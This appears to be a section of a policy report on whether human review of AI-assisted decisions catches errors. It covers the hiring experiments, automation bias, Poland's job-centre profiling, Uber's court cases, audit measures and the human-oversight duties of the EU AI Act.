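The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. In the hiring version, performance was the number of sums an applicant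 had added up correctly in five minutes, and recruiters earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

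| | Effect on choices by gender | Effect on choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Still favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic AI turned participants' preference for women into a preference for men, even though they had been warned. The fair AI removed the preference for women, so in that case software corrected a human bias. Participants followed the two systems about equally often.

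Participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The warning or the detailed table of grades that the professionals saw may partly explain why this result differs from the Washington one, but neither study tested that.

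Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, and those who had an AI's help earned no more than those who decided alone. Rejecting so much of the generic AI's advice presumably reduced the effect of its bias, but participants were not selectively rejecting the bad recommendations.

Participants who said they favoured a type of applicant chose that type more often, and the effect was about the same size whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that people might use a fair AI as a baseline for discriminating more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

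The experiment also shows that reducing bias and reducing mistakes can conflict. In the hiring task, the generic model classified 91% of applicants correctly and the fair one 85%, although the researchers didn't test either on a new set of people. A recruiter paid for performance therefore had some reason to follow the generic model, even though it discriminated. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Some may have recognised the bias and accepted it, in which case training them to spot it would not have helped.

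A short arithmetic test is a crude stand-in for a job, and recruiters normally know much more than six facts about an applicant. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion for the kind of oversight it tested, in which a person decides quickly, has no contact with the applicant and never learns who performed well. The professionals asked for feedback on results and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

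### When managers overrule a hiring test

Recruiters in real firms might do better, because they meet applicants and can notice things that a test misses. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier draft, the companies introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so the economists could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't have it yet.

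The test gave each applicant a colour, from green for the most promising to red for the least. Managers saw the colour but could hire anyone. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, workers with green scores stayed in the job 11% longer than those with middling ones. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, after accounting for other differences between locations.

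Managers generally did not improve on the test by overruling it. Among managers choosing from similar groups of applicants, those who overruled it more often hired workers who stayed for less time. If managers had mostly overruled the test because they knew something useful about an applicant, doing so more often should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule it for other reasons, such as personal bias or mistaken judgement.

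Length of stay is an imperfect measure of a good hire, since a manager may sensibly prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three. Managers who often overrule the test may also differ from other managers in ways that make staff leave sooner. The study shows that managers who made more exceptions had worse results on average, not that every exception was a mistake.

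The managers seem to have done worse than the suppliers who adjusted credit limits, probably because a manager filling a low-skilled job may have had little more than a short meeting to judge by. But the companies in the hiring study still did better with the test and a manager than with a manager alone. The study supports limiting how often managers overrule a good test, but it provides little evidence about whether they could catch a bad test's errors.

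### Telling the machine's bias from the reviewer's

A reviewer can pass on the software's bias, correct it or add her own, and the final choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Suppose there are 100 pairs of equally able applicants, each with one man and one woman. The software recommends the woman in 30 pairs, and recruiters who see its recommendations choose the woman in 40.

If the recruiters would have chosen the woman in 50 pairs without the software, they removed half of its bias and passed on the other half. If they would have chosen the woman in only 40 pairs without it, the software may have had no effect on them, and the remaining bias could be entirely their own. Distinguishing these cases requires results for the software alone, the recruiters alone and the two together.

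| Question | Comparison that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the reviewer pass on the software's bias? | People with biased software against people without software |
| Does the reviewer add a bias of her own? | People with fair software against the fair software alone |
| Does review reduce the software's bias? | People with biased software against the biased software alone |
| Do her changes fix mistakes? | Applicants she chose against the software's advice, compared with those it preferred, on a known result |

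The Washington study and the Joint Research Centre's experiment both answer the question about passing on bias. The experiment's data could also answer the other questions, because the researchers had the software's grade for every pair and the performance of every applicant. Hoffman and colleagues studied real hiring decisions, but they couldn't observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so they had to compare managers with one another instead of checking each exception.

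An employer could run a version of the test on its own hiring. It would submit pairs of invented applications that are identical except that the names suggest different genders or ethnic groups, and record how the software and then the recruiter treat each one. If the software ranks one of a pair 30th and the other 60th, and the recruiter reads only the top 40, she has no chance to correct the difference. The employer would also have to give her some of the low-ranked applications, without their scores, to find out whether she would correct it if she could.

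## Why do reviewers let errors through, and how can rubber-stamping be detected?

Two reviewers can approve the same wrong output for different reasons. One trusts the machine too much, while the other would have found the mistake if her employer had given her more than a minute to look. Their approvals look identical in the records, even though a warning about automation bias might help the first reviewer and the second needs more time.

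### Trust, rare errors and fluent mistakes

Automation bias is hard to measure because a reviewer who approves a wrong output might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a way around this that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The reviewer judges a case alone, then sees the machine's advice and may change her answer. Researchers count how often she switches from a right answer to the machine's wrong one. Suppose a pathologist judges 100 slides correctly, then gets wrong advice on 20 of them and adopts it on 5. A lack of skill can't explain those five errors, because she had already given the right answer.

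This method may understate the problem under most mandates, because a translator or doctor who checks a finished draft sees the machine's answer first and may never form an opinion of her own to abandon.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, which found that wrong advice from clinical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. A clinician who errs in 20% of cases unaided would err in about 25% with wrong advice. The meta-analysis covered few studies, on tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs, and the software was much simpler than today's language models.

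People also miss problems that the machine does not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this from aviation and monitoring tasks, as well as evidence that people follow incorrect advice. People may overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. If a translator checks 80 sheets a day and 1% of them are wrong, she will come across about four wrong sheets in a working week. Psychologists have found that people searching for targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of them when the targets are rare. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later. A reviewer whose first few hundred sheets are all correct may therefore stop looking closely.

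The clinical experiments described earlier can't show how large this effect is, because their machines were often wrong, in 30% of the mammograms for example. Reviewers whose machine is nearly always right may catch a smaller share of its errors than the reviewers in those experiments did. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same wrong outputs, but mix in many more correct outputs for one group.

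Fluent output makes mistakes harder to see. In the experiment with planted translation errors, only one of the six translators who worked without highlights noticed two swapped numbers. The sentence still read normally, so a translator could find the mistake only by comparing each number with the source. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that found automation bias even when people had a single task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking an output contributes to the bias. This evidence doesn't fully separate the effect of fluency from that of difficulty. To do that, researchers would have to put the same wrong dose into a smooth translation and a clumsy one, and compare how many reviewers found it.

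### Time, missing facts and the cost of disagreeing

Poland's job centres provide evidence from working conditions that experiments rarely reproduce. From 2014 to 2019 they used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, explains that the program used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Those in the third had access to very little help.

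The program was meant to be advisory. Counsellors could change the profile it produced, but had little time to consider doing so. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which would fill a working day. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions at all.

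No one compared these interviews with longer ones, so we can't tell from the figures how many mistakes the rush caused. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. More time probably helps most when the reviewer has something to check the output against.

The Polish counsellors often had nowhere suitable to record what they knew. The 22 possible answers to a question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, though both came up repeatedly. One counsellor said that if a person's only problem was having no address, she chose "too much competition". The program then scored an obstacle that the person had never mentioned. Jobseekers couldn't correct such entries because they did not see the screen, and some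 did not know that the counsellor was profiling them. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016.

Disagreeing with the program took more effort than agreeing with it. Counsellors had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, only when they changed a profile, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered every change. Agreement could also save work later, because counsellors saw some people in the third profile only twice a year; one counsellor said, "I don't have to take care of them."

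Requiring a written justification for overrides makes them easier for auditors to study, but also discourages counsellors from making them. If only disagreement needs a justification, an unsure counsellor has a reason to leave the profile unchanged.

*How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that researchers have focused on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected the effects of policy, organisation, professional role and technology. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists several mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. The quotas at UnitedHealth and the seconds spent on each claim at Cigna also suggest that some failures of review come from how managers organise the work.

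### When reviewers override sound output

If a reviewer and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, the reviewer must have introduced more errors than she corrected, so rubber-stamping can't be the cause.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early synthesis of such comparisons. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and people did with AI. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as under most review mandates.

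Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, makes it possible to compare results from tasks as different as diagnosis and image classification. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

When people working alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54).

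One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows this pattern clearly, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People reduced the error rate from 27% to 10% when classifying birds, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. But they raised the error rate from 27% to 31% when judging hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

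If that is right, a mandate is most useful where people are still better than the machine, and that range of tasks is shrinking. But an employer often doesn't know which is better, and comparing the two together with the better of the two alone sets a demanding standard. The comparison also slightly favours the one working alone, because luck partly determines which of two measured scores is higher. The meta-analysis covers only the outcomes researchers chose to measure, so it could miss the value of a reviewer who prevents a few very serious errors.

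The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and machines lost accuracy when people chose from fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when people created open-ended content, such as text or images (0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Post-editing a translation is closer to creating text than to choosing from a list. This may be one reason translators' review seems more useful than a doctor's choice between two diagnoses.

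Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a synthesis of experiments on generative AI alone, with almost no overlap in studies:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

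The newer synthesis doesn't change the overall conclusion. Its estimate of the loss is larger, but the margins of error overlap, so the loss may not have grown. Only 171 of its 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may not be typical. AI agents also searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

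The 2026 data differed from the 2024 meta-analysis on two points. In 2024, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the 2026 data, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Combinations of people and AI also did better when they handled separate parts of a task. The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments in which researchers had divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether this helped.

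Reviewers may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, at least in research settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered questions together with a computer missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from it, while it misled them on 1.7%. The paper cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, though this varied a lot with context. The kidney specialists who rejected half of the useful corrections fit that pattern. But participants in an experiment usually have no queue of 80 files and no manager who inspects their overrides, so rubber-stamping is probably more common at work than these studies suggest.

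### Five ways to look for rubber-stamping

Reviews of the research have paid little attention to how studies measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). An auditor has five main options:

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the output | It also depends on how accurate the machine is | Make trivial changes |
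| Time per case | Whether there was time to read the case | A slow reviewer can still miss the error | Leave files open |
| Seeded errors | The catch rate for planted mistakes | Real mistakes may be harder to find | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn reviewers |
| Blind second review | How often an independent person disagrees | The second person may be wrong | Select easy cases, or reveal the first decision |
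| Appeal results | How often contested decisions change | Few people appeal, and their cases aren't typical | Make appealing difficult |

Time per case is most useful for proving that a review did not happen. The median discharge sheet in the Seattle study had 243 words, which takes about a minute to read at an ordinary speed. A translator who approves it in ten seconds can't have read it, let alone compared it with the English. Above that minimum, time is a much weaker guide to how good the review was. In the planted-error experiment, faster translators did not produce noticeably worse texts.

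Planting errors for a reviewer to find measures the catch rate directly, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Whoever runs the test also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before they reach a patient or applicant.

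In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the machine's output or the original reviewer's decision. This can reveal real mistakes, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. But the second person also makes mistakes, so the disagreement rate can differ from the original reviewer's error rate. If two people each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases. Someone else has to settle those disagreements, and the radiologists who scored machine translations agreed so little that this could take a lot of work.

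Once the disagreements are settled, the auditor can count how many of the machine's mistakes the original reviewer approved. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, an auditor has to recheck 1,000 cases to find about 20 mistakes, and the estimate of the reviewer's catch rate will be as imprecise as one based on 20 planted errors.

The override rate and the time per case are easy to collect because software can record them automatically. Lonkar recommends logging the reviewer's action, the time it took, a reason code and any later correction. An auditor could use such a log to find reviewers who approve hundreds of files quickly without a single change, and then give them cases with deliberately planted errors. This test would distinguish inattentive reviewers from those whose machine is very accurate.

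### What Poland's figures show

Polish counsellors changed the program's category in 0.58% of cases. At that rate, a counsellor who profiled an average caseload of 234 people would change one or two profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so at least that many knew how.

The low rate is more likely due to short interviews and the extra effort of an override than to the program being nearly always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff said the program was useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The recorded interview times include asking the questions and entering the answers, so counsellors had even less time to consider the result.

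However, 0.58% understates the counsellors' influence, because they could change the result without overriding it. According to HIIG, some treated the computer's decision as final, but others adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. Counsellors also described making sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever their automatic score. When a counsellor picks answers to get the profile she wants, the records show agreement with the program instead of an override.

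The recorded overrides were not necessarily corrections, either. The ministry told counsellors in its training materials that they could change a profile if a person's attitude seemed inconsistent with his answers. Some overrides may therefore have penalised people simply because a counsellor distrusted them.

The other measures can't show whether reviewers were rubber-stamping either. Jobseekers had no way to appeal against their profile, so there are no appeal results, and the published figures include neither seeded errors nor a blind second review. It would also be hard to establish the correct category afterwards. Researchers could check who later found work, but the profile affected a person's chances because it determined what help they could get.

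The evidence makes rubber-stamping likely in many offices, but it doesn't show how many people received the wrong profile. The program ended for a different reason. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind it was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the program in 2019.

### Uber's reviewers in court

Courts have to decide whether a review was real without experimental evidence. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions alone, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

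Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that members of its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand, with two of them making the final decision. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's information. According to the law firm De Clercq, a lower court had accepted much the same account in 2021, including a rule that the two employees had to agree, and on that basis found "meaningful human intervention".

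The appeal court wanted evidence of what the employees had done. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to blocked drivers before deciding whether to close their accounts. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (translation by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court).

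The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision.

The court therefore gave more weight to evidence of human involvement in the individual case than to a description of the general procedure. This makes it harder to defend a procedure that exists only on paper, but it still tests whether someone took part rather than whether the decision was right. An interviewer can listen to someone and still follow the software. Uber's two-person rule was also weaker than it sounds if both employees saw the fraud alert before forming a view, because they could easily make the same mistake. A record of how many alerts the team had investigated and rejected might have strengthened Uber's case, though it would have the usual weaknesses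 of an override rate.

The finding also affected what the drivers could learn. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) points out that the court applied the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's reasoning only to solely automated decisions. A company that proves real human involvement may thus avoid explaining the software, even if the software largely determined the outcome. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading and prefers that of the Austrian regulator, which has granted such a request for a decision that was not fully automated.

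Two years after the ruling, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) noted that meaningful human intervention had still not been fully defined. European guidelines say that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", but they set no minimum review time or minimum share of errors caught to distinguish real involvement from fabricated involvement.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over a different group of account closures. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, no person was involved when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or when it blocked or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It denies ever automating permanent removals and says its policies include human review, according to Reuters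 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Because the Dutch authority found no reviewer in these cases, it did not have to decide how much a reviewer must do.

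## Which rules and working conditions make review catch more errors?

To help reviewers catch more errors, a manager can change what they see, which cases they get, how they are trained and how much time they have. Researchers have tested most of these changes only in short experiments. Planting known errors among real cases, a practice that comes from airport security, has the longest record of use in workplaces.

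### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion can compare the two. Baum and Laux point out that two people can hold the same position in a process while one forms her judgement independently and the other relies on the machine to form hers. A reviewer's value as an independent check often depends on that difference.

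Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the advice. The 199 online participants had to pick ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Those who had to think first followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but liked these designs less.

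Answering before seeing the machine's output can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The kidney specialists described earlier also answered first, and then missed about half of the corrections GPT-5 offered. Answering first is therefore more useful when the machine is often wrong than when it is usually right.

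Requiring translators to form their own version first would also eliminate the time saved by machine translation, because they would have to translate the sheet from scratch. In the Boston experiment, that took more than twice as long as editing. It would be faster to list the doses, dates and warnings in the English original before opening the Spanish draft, but no one appears to have tested this.

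### Explanations, confidence scores and highlights

Explanations meant to show reviewers where the machine went wrong can also lead them to accept its mistakes. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12 points, but, as described earlier, faulty explanations did not make them more suspicious. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If an explanation is equally persuasive when the machine is right and when it is wrong, it helps reviewers catch more errors only if they can check it against something else.

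A confidence score, the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, has a similar limit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that showing the score helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not by itself improve their decisions. A reviewer who finds the same cases hard as the machine does can see from a low score that the answer may be wrong, but the score doesn't help her find the right one.

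Highlighting doubtful passages raised the share of errors translators caught from 44% to at least 60% in the small planted-error experiment. But highlights might also draw attention away from unmarked text. Suppose they mark 70% of the errors and a translator catches 60% of those, but now skims the unmarked text and catches only 10% of the errors there. She would catch 45% of all errors, about the same as translators without highlights. A hospital should therefore test how many unmarked errors its translators find, as well as whether highlights help on average.

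All these results come from experiments, though some of the participants were professionals working on realistic material.

### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A confidence score may be more useful for deciding which outputs a person checks. Suppose a hospital's translation program produces 1,000 sheets, of which 50 are wrong, and the translator has time to check 200. As in the earlier invented example, she corrects 60% of the wrong sheets she checks and introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. She can choose the 200 at random, or she can take the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, which include 70% of the wrong sheets. The last column of the table shows the results if she had time to check all 1,000.

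| | 200 at random | 200 with the lowest scores | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sheets she checks | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Wrong sheets she corrects | 6 | 21 | 30 |
| Wrong sheets she checks but misses | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Wrong sheets nobody checks | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Correct sheets she spoils | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Wrong sheets that reach patients | 48 | 32 | 39 |

Random checking barely helps. Checking only the doubtful sheets removes about a third of the errors. It leaves fewer errors than checking everything, with a fifth of the work. Only 1.9% of the 800 high-scoring sheets are wrong, which is below this translator's break-even rate of about 3.2%. If she checked them, she would correct 9 and spoil about 16. A more careful translator, who spoiled fewer than about 1.1% of correct sheets, would do better to check all 1,000.

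The weakness is that nobody checks the 15 wrong sheets with high scores, so they reach patients however good the translator is. Suppose an update makes the program misread a common abbreviation but still give the affected sheets high scores, which adds 20 wrong sheets to the unchecked pile. The translator's 200 sheets still include 35 wrong ones, and she still corrects 21 of them, so her records look the same. But the number of wrong sheets that reach patients rises from 32 to 52.

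She could use 20 of her 200 checks on a random sample of the high-scoring sheets. In 50 batches of this size, she would correct about 11 wrong sheets from these samples before the update and 26 after it. The hospital would eventually notice the increase, but not within a few days.

Real scores may sort errors less well than in this example. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o assign 1,200 questions to the British prime minister to 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. With the default settings, 36% of the labels had a score below 0.99. The model agreed with the coders on 69.6% of all questions and on 83.6% of those above the threshold, so the low-scoring 36% contained about 65% of the errors, which is less than twice the share expected by chance.

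The same threshold flagged between 0.9% and 41% of the labels for review across eight versions of the prompt and output format, although all eight were about equally accurate. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, nearly every label had a score close to one, including the wrong ones. This may be partly because the software sometimes read the score from a point in the text before the final answer. A hospital that changed its prompt without rechecking the threshold could still lose most of its human review without noticing.

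Another possible signal is disagreement. The model is run with several prompts, and a person reviews only the cases where its answers differ. In Yorke's data, the reviewer would have checked 24% of the questions and seen just under half of the default version's errors. For 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, since a question about a women's refuge can reasonably count as crime or as social welfare, but the rest are errors that asking the same model again would not reveal.

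Selective review has worked in one large trial in ordinary practice, the Swedish breast screening programme, where the software's score determined which mammograms got a second reader. Several of the laws described earlier would not permit the version in the table. Section 1557 requires a qualified translator to review every machine translation it covers, including the 800 that the program rates as high-confidence. If a lender in the EU sent only doubtful refusals to a loan officer, the other refusals would be solely automated, and the lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

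### Training and workload

Warnings about automation bias are easy to give, but the evidence that they work is weak. The professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment knew that the AI could lead them to discriminate, and it still shifted their choices towards men. The Pakistani doctors had completed a 20-hour course, yet flawed advice still appears to have lowered their accuracy by about 29 points. Their trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

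Letting reviewers see the machine fail during training looks more promising. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants learned to run a simulated process-control system, and some of them saw a diagnostic aid fail during the training. Those participants later checked more of the aid's advice, though not all of it. Encouraging loan officers to question the AI also helped in Tian Lu's field experiment.

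Reviewers need enough time to use their training. At the pace of the Boston linguists, a translator could edit about 20 discharge sheets of the Seattle length in an eight-hour day, or a quarter of a queue of 80. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people in four workshops 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had awarded to 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded people's experiences but not how many errors they caught, so they can't show whether these strategies find more errors.

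EU rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes at a stretch of searching X-ray images of bags when the bags arrive without a pause, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work. Buser and colleagues (2023), in *Time on Task and Task Load in Visual Inspection*, tested longer sessions over four months at an international airport. Screeners who worked for up to an hour kept finding about the same share of planted weapons when the flow of bags was light or average. When the flow was heavy, they sped up and found a smaller share as the session went on.

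Tiredness within a session may matter less than managers assume. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this in the English breast screening programme, on about 1.2 million women. Two people read each batch of mammograms. In half the batches, the second reader used a different order, so that the two readers' attention would lapse on different women. This made almost no difference: readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. A limit on cases per hour therefore has better support than a limit on hours alone. Neither trial involved people checking a machine's conclusions, and no trial appears to have tested a legal limit on that work.

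### Planted errors and the airport record

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's catch rate, and they may also raise it by making errors less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found that people caught more rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback.

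Airports apply the idea during real work. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag. After the screener reacts or lets the bag pass, the software shows her a message that the item was artificial. American airports have used this method, called threat image projection, since the early 2000s, and EU rules on screeners' regular training include it.

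Two decades of use at airports show that an industry can plant errors every day without stopping work. They are much weaker evidence that planting them helps screeners find more real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through. In 2015 undercover testers carried mock weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Those tests covered body searches as well as bags, so they don't measure how well planted images work, but routine planting did not guarantee a secure checkpoint.

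The airports also show that an employer's own tests can mislead. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration's data on planted images were incomplete. In a separate programme of covert tests, outside testers recorded lower pass rates than the airports' own staff had when they ran the tests.

A hospital could add four sheets with planted errors to the 80 that a translator reviews each day. After a year it would have nearly 900 results, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about three percentage points. The planted errors would have to be difficult, such as two swapped doses, because a translator who learns that wrong sheets contain obvious nonsense will look for nonsense. In Wolfe's experiments, people who found more targets did so partly by becoming more willing to report one, which also produces false alarms. The hospital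 would therefore also need to count how many correct sheets she changes for the worse, especially in Spanish, where the machine makes few errors.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name) must design them so that overseers have the powers described earlier, such as overriding or stopping the system, and can remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend use of a system if certain risks appear.

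If a bank bought credit-scoring software with a working override button but forbade its loan officers to use it, the provider would have met its duty under Article 14, while the bank would have breached Article 26 by withholding authority. It is less clear whether a bank would breach Article 26 if it gave officers the authority but only 20 seconds per case, because the Act mentions support without setting a minimum time. Neither article requires reviewers to judge a case before seeing the machine's output, or employers to plant errors. Awareness of automation bias, the condition the Act names most explicitly, is among the conditions with the weakest evidence that they help reviewers catch errors.

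Another article of the Act requires organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The 2026 amendment adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An organisation can therefore comply by offering a course, even if no one who takes it learns to find errors.

The same amendment postponed the oversight duties to December 2027 for hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Many systems will be exempt for longer. For example, a company that sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 may keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design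 hasn't changed. The exemption protects companies that invested before the rules applied, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign an old product, even if the change would make errors easier to spot.

Companies that follow an officially published European standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October. It includes clauses on testing for automation bias, on overloaded overseers, and on functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. If the final version requires a real test with people, providers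 will have to measure automation bias, which the Act only requires overseers to be aware of. To fill the gap, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, published practical recommendations in December 2025 in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

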